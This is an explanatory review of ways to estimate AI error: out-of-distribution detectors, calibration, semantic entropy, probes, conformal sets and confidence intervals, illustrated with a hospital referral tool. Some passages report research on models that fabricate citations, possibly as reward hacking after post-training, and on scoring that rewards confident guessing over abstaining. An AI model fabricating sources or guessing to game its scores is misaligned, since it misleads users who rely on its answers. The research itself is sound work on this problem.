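Newer detectors and networks do better on the older tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) applied 21 detectors to EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers it tested, using 11 established sets of OOD images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best detector for each set had a miss rate ranging from 1.2% on the easiest set, which contained plants, to 48.2% on the hardest. Some of the older sets contain images that do belong to ImageNet classes, which makes detectors look worse than they are. On NINCO, a set from which researchers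 had removed such images, the miss rate was 16.9%.

The researchers then built a harder test from ImageNet's labelling errors. An earlier project had re-examined ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Trained annotators reviewed these using reverse image search, a language model's description and a list of similar classes. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One showed a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 did contain an ImageNet object. The annotators could not settle the remaining 980, so the correct answers in OOD tests can be uncertain.

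On the 655 confirmed images, the best detector for EVA02-L missed 65.0%, and no other classifier did much better. This was hard to see from the AUROC. Its best value was 84.2%, slightly higher than the 83.3% on the hardest older set, where the miss rate was 48.2%. The new test is close to a worst case, because people had already mistaken all of these images for members of an ImageNet class. A system whose odd inputs are mostly like the invoice should do far better. But the clinic's most dangerous OOD letters may be the ones that look like ordinary referrals.

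Choosing the detector with the best published score may not help much. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on the same photographs but with different methods. SCALE had the best average rank, which was only about fifth. The kind of out-of-distribution data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of model and detector for another 21%. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the version researchers usually test them on.

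More accurate models were not reliably better at detection. The average AUROC rose with model accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, then declined slightly. The correlation in the declining part was only −0.08, so the safer conclusion is that further accuracy did not help. The main study covered a single architecture, so architectural differences did not affect the comparison of training methods, but the results are weaker evidence about newer networks.

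There is less evidence for text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model that others had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs derived from image captions. At a 5% false alarm rate, four scores computed from the model's logits missed 95% to 96% of these new pairs, and flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95%. The misses may matter less to a user than these figures suggest, because the new pairs had the same three possible labels as the old ones and the model may have answered many of them correctly.

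### Conformal p-values

A developer who sets a threshold from past inputs can only say that the false alarm rate will be about 5%. Conformal p-values turn this into a precise guarantee, and they work with any of the scores above:

1. Set aside *n* ordinary letters that played no part in training the model or fitting the score. These are the calibration letters.
2. Compute the score of each, with higher scores for stranger letters.
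3. When a new letter arrives, compute its score and count the calibration letters that score at least as high. Call this number *b*.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + *b*) / (*n* + 1).
5. Flag the letter if *p* is no greater than α, the false alarm rate the clinic is willing to accept.

If 4 of 199 calibration letters score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/200, or 2.5%. A clinic that accepts a 5% false alarm rate would flag the letter.

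An ordinary letter is guaranteed to have at most a probability α of triggering a flag. If the 199 calibration letters and one new ordinary letter are ranked by score, the new letter is equally likely to be in any of the 200 places. Its *p* is 5% or less only if it is among the 10 highest, and the chance of that is 10/200. Ties can only reduce this chance. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the model or the score is.

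It does require the letters to be exchangeable, meaning every order in which the 200 letters could have arrived was equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging population satisfy this. If a clerk picked tidy letters for calibration, or family doctors have since switched to a new referral form, ordinary new letters may score higher than the calibration letters, and the false alarm rate could be far above 5%.

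Even with exchangeable letters, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. Across sets of 199 letters, the long-run rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so 3% or 7% would not be unusual. With 1,999 letters, the standard deviation falls to about 0.5 points. Very small sets are useless for strict thresholds because *p* cannot be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). A clinic with 50 calibration letters could never flag anything at α = 1%.

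The guarantee's main limitation is that it covers false alarms, not detection. Random scores would satisfy it and catch only 5% of the strange letters. A *p* of 2.5% also doesn't mean that the letter has a 2.5% chance of being ordinary, because that chance also depends on how common strange letters are.

### The case that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better thresholds and formulas cannot fix these detectors, because their scores don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Feature distances measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit scores measure the model's uncertainty about which of its labels to give. Training teaches a classifier what distinguishes its own classes from one another, but doesn't push it to learn what would distinguish them from something it has never been trained on.

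In their simplest example, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. A network can separate cats from vehicles using only features that animals share, and the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, even though the animals look different. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

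To find out how much of this affects larger networks, Li and colleagues paired four ImageNet classifiers with three sets of OOD images: new object classes, textures, and plants and animals. For each pair, they trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, and tested it on held-out images. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD features, which no real detector has. Even so, it could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder sets. Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features.

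The oracle is a reasonable estimate of what the features allow but not a strict limit, so "irreducible" is too strong. It is a linear classifier, which can only divide the features with a flat boundary. If ordinary inputs formed a ball and OOD inputs a shell around it, a linear classifier would do badly, while a distance score would separate them perfectly.

Li and colleagues used both ordinary and OOD images to find the directions in which the features varied most, then kept the number of these directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, so the features often contained useful information that irrelevant variation had obscured in the ordinary Mahalanobis score. But the best selection depended on the OOD data, so a developer who does not know what kinds of OOD inputs to expect cannot know which directions to keep.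 For one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect new object classes made detection of textures and of plants and animals considerably worse.

Logit scores also confuse uncertainty about the label with novelty. An ordinary letter about a patient on the borderline between urgent and routine should get a probability near 50%, although nothing about it is new. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that logit scores could barely distinguish these from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Logit scores can also miss inputs that are new. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

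Krumpl and colleagues found that MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified ordinary images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ordinary images with only 67.7%. Not every detector has this gap. GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both comparisons.

GRAM's independence is a drawback for anyone who mainly wants to catch errors. On ordinary images, GRAM separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 50.0%, the same as guessing, while MSP's AUROC was 84.8%. A clinician worried about wrong recommendations would do better with MSP, even though it measures the wrong thing by Li and colleagues' standard.

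### Replies

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors often work. A miss rate of 1.2% on plants is excellent, and a hospital that mainly wants to catch invoices and blank pages may need nothing better. Li and colleagues accept that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but argue that this success depends on the OOD inputs happening to produce unusual features or uncertain labels. Even within the textures set, which is fairly easy for most detectors, logit scores did no better than chance on striped patterns. This seems to be a good reason not to trust a detector on unknown shifts, but it doesn't rule out using one for a shift on which somebody has tested it.

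Developers can also train the classifier on some outliers. Outlier exposure does this by penalising the model for favouring any class on an example from a collection of outliers. Zhang and colleagues found that this helps mainly when the outliers in training resemble those in the test. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, outlier exposure gave an AUROC of 88.3% on near OOD images, compared with 80.9% for the energy score. On far OOD images it gave 81.4%, slightly below the 82.4% for nearest-neighbour distance.

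Li and colleagues answer this reply with their own test, in which outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers they had used. It also reduced the model's accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar classes. They object similarly to adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it did badly on hamsters and mice. If the clinic trained its tool to answer "neither" to invoices, this might do little to help it with letters meant for another department.

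A developer could instead train an ensemble, several networks trained on the same data, and treat disagreement among them as a sign that an input is novel. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement reflects a shortage of training data. With unlimited ordinary data the networks would all agree, yet OOD inputs would still exist. They tested this with a single network by approximating the range of models compatible with the data, and found that detection got worse as ordinary data increased. The argument is convincing in the limit of unlimited data, but most developers are far from that limit, so an ensemble may still be useful to them.

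Another kind of detector uses a generative model to estimate the probability density *p*(*x*) of ordinary inputs, and flags inputs with low density. Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example why this can fail. Ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD values follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values gives an AUROC of about 85.5%, because it assigns the same density to −2 as to 2. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, gets about 92.1%, because it assigns lower density to higher values. If the OOD values had been centred on −2 instead, the same wrong model would have got 7.9%. The best way to rank inputs depends on where the OOD values lie, and *p*(*x*) contains no information about that.

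Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more varied data also help. But DINOv2, a large vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an oracle error of more than 5% on new object classes, and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' experiments with vision-language models, which measure how well an image matches a piece of text, suggest that detectors lack information about possible outliers. A detector can compare an image with the names of both ordinary classes and possible outliers. It flags the image if *A* / (*A* + *B*) is low, where *A* is the image's total similarity to the ordinary names and *B* is its total similarity to the outlier names. Averaged over eight models, the miss rate on the 655 difficult images was 77.8% without outlier names. It fell to 58.6% when a language model suggested 20 close relatives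 of each ordinary class, and to 13.8% when the researchers supplied the outliers' true names.

Li and colleagues do not discuss this use of outlier names, and the result partly counts against their argument. These models' features could separate most of the outliers, so much of the error was reducible. But the detector had to be given information about what the outliers were, and the same information made the difference when they selected directions for the Mahalanobis score.

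### When detection is learnable

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from ordinary examples alone. The algorithm knows which pairs of ordinary and OOD distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces. Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any desired error and confidence level, some fixed number of examples is enough for every possible pair. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always eventually stops and succeeds, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every pair.

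| What is known about the distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD inputs occupy regions that do not overlap | No | No |
| No overlap, and the ordinary region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| There is a gap of at least a known width between the regions | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
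| No overlap, and the density of ordinary or OOD inputs changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, the ordinary region is convex, and ordinary inputs have a probability density | Yes | No, even if the region has a bounded size |

Detection can fail even when the ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD) regions don't overlap. However many ordinary examples the algorithm has, the OOD region could lie in the gaps between them, and infinitely many pairs of ordinary and OOD distributions would be compatible with those examples.

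A gap between the ordinary and OOD regions solves this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the examples, and accepts an input only if it lies outside the OOD region in all of them. If the gap is wider than τ, any input within τ of an ordinary example must be acceptable. The procedure then amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector with *k* = 1 and threshold τ. Once the examples are dense enough to cover the ordinary region, it will raise few false alarms and miss no OOD inputs.

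The number of examples needed to cover a region grows rapidly with the number of features. Covering a square whose sides are 10 times τ takes on the order of 100 examples, and covering a cube with sides of the same length takes on the order of 1,000. Networks commonly have hundreds of features, so no dataset could cover the region unless the data vary in only a few directions.

These results show that detection from ordinary data is possible in principle, which Li and colleagues do not quite deny. They do not discuss learnability theory, but their dog example shows how the conditions for detection can fail in practice. There may well be a gap between cats and dogs in the original photographs, but the network's features removed it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks happen to have favourable properties. The 655 ImageNet images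 fit that explanation, since they are the ones most likely to lie where there is hardly any gap.

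## Estimating the uncertainty of a single output

An out-of-distribution detector does not tell a clinician how likely the recommendation on her screen is to be wrong. A good confidence score would.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if, for every value *c* that it takes,

P(output is right | score = *c*) = *c*

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) credits this requirement to Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasters in 1982. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

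Researchers usually check calibration by grouping outputs into bins with similar scores and computing the expected calibration error (ECE). If bin *b* contains *n*_b of the *N* outputs,

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average score in bin *b*|

Suppose the clinic's tool attaches a score to each of its 10,000 recommendations.

| Average score | Recommendations | Right | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
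|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 7,960 | 99.5% | 0.5 |
| 95% | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96% | 1 |
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 |

The ECE is 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.05 percentage points. It is low because the bottom row, where recommendations are wrong twice as often as the scores imply, contains only 5% of the letters. Yet that row contains half of the 200 errors. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all 10,000 letters, the average score would be 97.95% and the accuracy 98%, so the ECE would be 0.05 points. The overconfidence in the bottom row would cancel most of the underconfidence in the other two.

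### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

Suppose another tool makes the same recommendations but gives every one a score of 98%. It is right 98% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But its scores can't help users find the 200 errors, because the errors have the same score as the correct recommendations.

The AUROC measures how well a tool's scores separate wrong recommendations from right ones. With ties counted as half, it is about 84% for the first tool and 50% for the rival, which is no better than chance. If the clinician had time to read 500 letters and chose those with the lowest scores from the first tool, she would find 100 errors. With the rival, she would have to choose at random and would find about 10.

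A score can also separate right outputs from wrong ones well but be badly calibrated. A tool that gave 60% to every right recommendation and 59% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 100% and an ECE of about 40 points. Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor separation, because the developer can look up how often past outputs with each score were right and report that figure instead. Doing this to a constant score only produces another constant, so a buyer should ask for the AUROC as well as the ECE.

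### Uncertainty from the world and from ignorance

Marusich, Files and colleagues call uncertainty aleatoric if it comes from the data and epistemic if it comes from the model (*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*). Suppose a letter mentions three weeks of joint pain and nothing else, and 40 of every 100 patients with such a letter turn out to have early inflammatory arthritis. Even a perfect model could only assign such a patient a 40% probability of having it, and a million more training letters would not improve on that, so this uncertainty is aleatoric.

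Uncertainty about a person's birthday is epistemic. The date is fixed and the family know it, but a model cannot work it out if its training data omit it. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The clinician should respond differently to the two kinds of uncertainty. In the joint pain case, more information about the patient, such as a blood test, would help. If the tool is uncertain because its training data lacked a rare disease, the letter may already contain everything a specialist needs. Marusich and colleagues warn that even these categories may be too broad to guide decisions, and they suggest finer ones, such as incomplete or inconsistent information. Most confidence scores are even less informative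 because they combine both kinds in one number.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities. Using them takes almost no extra computation, but some companies do not release them. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests running a closed model's answer through an open model instead. This takes little computation, but it measures the open model's uncertainty rather than the closed model's.

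The probability a model assigns to a text is a poor guide to whether the text is true. An answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 13%, so long answers look doubtful even when they are true. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. For example, a model asked what disease a letter suggests might assign 35% to "giant cell arteritis", 30% to "GCA" and 25% to "temporal arteritis". These are all names for the same disease, so the model assigns it 90% in total, but no single wording has more than 35%.

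Later training can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, and contrast them with the loss of calibration that can follow. The pretraining loss function penalises badly calibrated probabilities, but reinforcement learning need not preserve calibration because it rewards particular answers.

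Calibration would not stop a model from writing falsehoods. A calibrated model with no information about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1 in 365 and then writes one of them. The low probability correctly indicates that the date is almost certainly wrong, but the user sees only the date and not its probability.

### Stated confidence

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, which adds one line of output. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that this stated confidence can predict whether an answer is right, and may be better calibrated than token probabilities. But models are often overconfident, and the quality of the stated confidence varies with the model, the task and how the user asks. Vardi and Sedoc add that a model may state high confidence in a recommendation and then reverse it when asked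 again.

Models also make poor use of their own stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, then compared their choices to answer or abstain with those their stated confidence implied. On two sets of very hard questions, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, agreement fell sharply as the penalty rose, because the models kept answering. Telling them to use their confidence to decide made a negligible difference. Supplying the optimal decision rule could improve scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so the stated confidence seems to have contained some information the models were not acting on. A clinic that wants to use stated confidence would probably do better to apply a cut-off itself than to ask the model to abstain.

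### Agreement between repeated answers

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Because the three answers differed, a reader could tell they were guesses, whereas a single answer would have looked like a fact.

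SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method, automatically samples several answers and measures how far they contradict one another. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that such methods work with any model and need no training data, but take more computation because the model has to run several times.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple form of this check in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. They used four leading models of late 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The paper reports the share of questions answered correctly and that share minus the share answered wrongly. The error rates below are calculated from these two figures.

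| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also removed 8% to 27% of the right answers. That is worthwhile for many users. Still, between 13% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the answers that passed were wrong. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, such as the years in which a nineteenth-century Mexican politician was vice president, so error rates in ordinary use should be lower.

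Vardi and Sedoc extend the check by varying the question as well as repeating it. They reorder the options, make the case more specific and move it to related settings, then record whether the recommendation changes. Recommendations that stayed the same under more of these changes tended to be ones people independently agreed on. The association was positive for all seven models tested and statistically significant for six. Human agreement is weaker evidence than a known right answer, but the method is meant for decisions that have none.

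### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word would treat "GCA" and "giant cell arteritis" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the sampled answers by meaning. A second, smaller model checks whether each answer implies the other, and puts them in the same group if both do. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, then

SE = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a model gives five answers about one letter: "giant cell arteritis", "GCA", "temporal arteritis", "polymyalgia rheumatica" and "migraine". The first three form one group and the other two each form their own, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32, or 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if all five had different meanings. Without grouping, these answers would have scored 1.61, because no two have the same wording.

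Generating the five answers takes five runs of the model, and comparing every pair in both directions takes up to 20 more checks. A question with several good answers can cause a false alarm. For example, five samples that each name a different effective drug for gout would score 1.61 even though none of them is wrong.

Published results vary a great deal. *BEACON* (2026) found an AUROC of only 59.5% for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 57.9% for the best of several approximations to SelfCheckGPT. A combination of 31 measures, including semantic entropy, reached 82.5%. That figure comes from the best run of the paper's own method on its own benchmark, so it probably overstates how well the combination works. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of semantic entropy's failures to its use of probabilities, which discard part of the information in the logits,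 as the maximum softmax probability does. It reports significantly better detection with a score computed from the logits.

Long answers need a different version because they contain many claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) draws 25 answers to the same prompt and classifies each by whether it supports, contradicts or does not address a given claim. The score is the entropy of the shares of answers in these three classes. Awkwardly, it is zero both when all 25 answers support the claim and when all 25 contradict it.

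### Errors that repeat

Every method based on agreement misses an error that the model repeats in every sample. If all five answers about the letter had been "migraine" and the patient had giant cell arteritis, the semantic entropy would have been zero. Kalai and colleagues found a similar case when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. All ten answers were wrong, but two distinct answers can give a semantic entropy of at most 0.69, less than the 1.10 for three different birthdays. The paper attributes the error to the model receiving the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters, and resampling does not change that.

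*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied consistent errors, which recur across samples. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but consistent errors stayed as common or became more so. All four types of detector tested had serious difficulty detecting consistent errors. If this pattern continues, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

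The same study found that consistent errors often differ between models, and that adding information from a second model's internal activity significantly improved detection. The second model should not be too similar to the first. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that agreement between a model and a judge from the same family may reflect a shared mistake. Even unrelated models could share a mistake that is common on the web, or an answer that new guidance has made out of date.

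### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right. A developer collects answers that graders have labelled right or wrong, records the activations *h* that accompanied each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

matches the labels as well as possible. Using the probe then costs almost nothing, because the model computes its activations anyway. The expensive parts are the labelled answers and access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents a model over the internet will not normally have.

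*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's activations contain information useful for estimating uncertainty. A 2023 study found signs that models encode whether a question can be answered, even when they invent an answer. A 2024 study trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which avoided repeated sampling and kept the quality of detection. Like semantic entropy, such a probe would presumably be poor at detecting errors that a model makes consistently, because its training labels would mark them as certain.

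Probes can also fail on errors unlike those in their training data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) cites a finding that a probe trained to detect intentionally misleading answers did not work on unintentionally misleading ones. A probe's good results on one kind of question are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

### Conformal prediction sets

Instead of scoring one answer, a system can give a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Conformal prediction does this for any classifier. For the hospital's other tool, which sends letters to rheumatology, cardiology or dermatology, the steps are:

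1. Take *n* past letters whose correct departments the staff know, and which played no part in training.
2. Score each letter as 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to the correct department.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For a new letter, include every department with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

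With 99 letters and a miss rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set includes every department with a probability of at least 20%. For a letter with probabilities of 70% for rheumatology, 25% for cardiology and 5% for dermatology, the set contains rheumatology and cardiology.

The set will contain the correct department with at least 90% probability, however poor the tool's own probabilities are. The proof uses the same ranking argument as conformal p-values, and also assumes that old and new letters are exchangeable.

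But 90% is an average over letters. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 letters are legible, and their sets contain the right department 98% of the time, which makes 8,820 successes. The other 1,000 letters are barely legible, and their sets contain the right department only 18% of the time, which adds 180. The total is 9,000, so the guarantee holds, but a clinician who trusts the 90% for a barely legible letter will usually be misled.

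The clinic could get a 90% guarantee for barely legible letters, or for any other group with enough past letters, by calibrating on that group separately. It cannot get one for an individual letter, because no past letter matches it in every respect that might matter.

A large set is still a useful warning. If the triage tool returned both "urgent" and "routine", the clinician would know to read the letter herself. This method is harder to apply to language models because they have no fixed list of answers. A developer can build the set from sampled answers, but the set will then miss any right answer that the model never produces.

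### How scoring can reward guessing

A model could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, so even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing better than abstaining. Their 2025 paper examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

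Developers use such scores to choose training methods and to decide which models to release, so a change that reduces errors can appear to make a model worse. For all four models, the consistency check on SimpleQA removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of two OpenAI models on the same questions, o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time but had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

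They propose that tests should subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points and a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, guessing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 75%. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this case as 2, but its formula gives 3.) With stated penalties, the consistency check raised the scores of all four models, so developers would have had a reason to adopt it.

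The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not prove that models guess because of how they are scored. OpenAI acknowledges in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in a talk on it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Naboulsi tested a related claim, that training rewards models for answers that look well sourced. He put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Fabricated citations appeared in 4.8% of answers before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and in 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. Models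 that had simply learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request, real or not. He concludes "possibly, but not proven" and notes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

Another objection is that models do not follow the stated rule well. In the *Nature* experiment, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but without the consistency check all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found the same reluctance to abstain. This is evidence against stating penalties as a quick fix for existing models, but it is consistent with the argument, which implies that models developed under the usual scoring will guess too much.

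*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring only amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed database, did sums with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be of little use as a general assistant, so the reply shows that falsehoods are avoidable but not how much usefulness developers would have to give up to avoid them.

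Xing, writing on ScienceAlert, objects that companies selling to consumers have little reason to change, because users want confident answers to every question and estimating uncertainty requires more computation. This seems right about some consumer products, but a clinic that bears the consequences of every missed urgent patient has different incentives. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could do well on their tests and still guess too often in ordinary use.

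Better scoring would also do little to reduce consistent errors. A penalty for wrong answers favors models that withhold answers they rate as doubtful, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time may not rate it as doubtful.

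## Estimating a rate from samples and imperfect detectors

So far, we have assumed the clinic knows that exactly 200 of its 10,000 recommendations were wrong. A real clinic would rarely know this, because a clinician would have to read every letter to find out. Instead, she could read a random sample, or the clinic could use a detector to label all the letters and then correct for the detector's mistakes. Both methods give an estimate, and the clinic needs to know how far off it could be.

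### Intervals for a sample

Suppose the clinician reads 300 letters chosen at random and finds 6 wrong recommendations. The estimated error rate is 2%, but another 300 letters might have contained 3 errors or 10. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method for computing it should give a range that contains the true rate for 95% of the samples the clinic might have drawn. If *p̂* is the estimated rate and *n* the number of outputs, the textbook interval is

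*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

or 0.4% to 3.6% in this case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this interval is unreliable for small samples. In their simulations with 100 test questions, it contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It also shrinks to a single point when a sample contains no errors, as though the clinic had proved the tool perfect.

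They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 6 errors in 300 letters, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. The Clopper–Pearson lower limit is the error rate at which only 2.5% of samples of 300 letters would contain 6 or more errors, and the upper limit is the rate at which only 2.5% would contain 6 or fewer. This interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval.

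A more precise estimate requires reading many more letters. If the clinician read 3,000 letters and found 60 errors, the Wilson interval would still run from 1.6% to 2.6%. Comparing two tools is even harder. If one tool got 6 of 300 letters wrong and a rival got 12 of another 300 wrong, the estimated difference would be 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both systems the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, so that an unusually hard set of questions affects both systems.

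### The rule of three

Suppose the clinician reads 300 letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the letters are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so a true rate of up to about 1% is compatible with the sample at 95% confidence. At that rate, the clinic's 10,000 letters would contain about 100 errors.

The same calculation for any *n* gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the clinician would have to read about 3,000 letters without finding an error. The 3/*n* limit is one-sided, so the upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 errors in 300 is slightly higher, at 1.2%.

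The rule also holds only if the grader notices every error. If the clinician noticed only 90% of them, the limit would rise from 1% to 1.1%. The adjustment can be much larger when nobody knows in advance what the failures look like. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. But the researchers assumed only that their search would find any kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. Their limit was 0.00286%, more than six times as high.

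### Outputs that are not independent

All these calculations treat each output as a separate piece of evidence. If the 300 letters came from 30 family doctors, ten from each, a doctor who writes confusing letters could account for several errors at once. The standard correction multiplies the variance of the estimated rate by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of outputs from each source and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same source. With ρ at 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 300 letters are worth only about 107 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a 2% error rate then runs from 0.6% to 6.8%. If the clinician had found no errors, the rule of three would leave a rate of up to 2.8% open.

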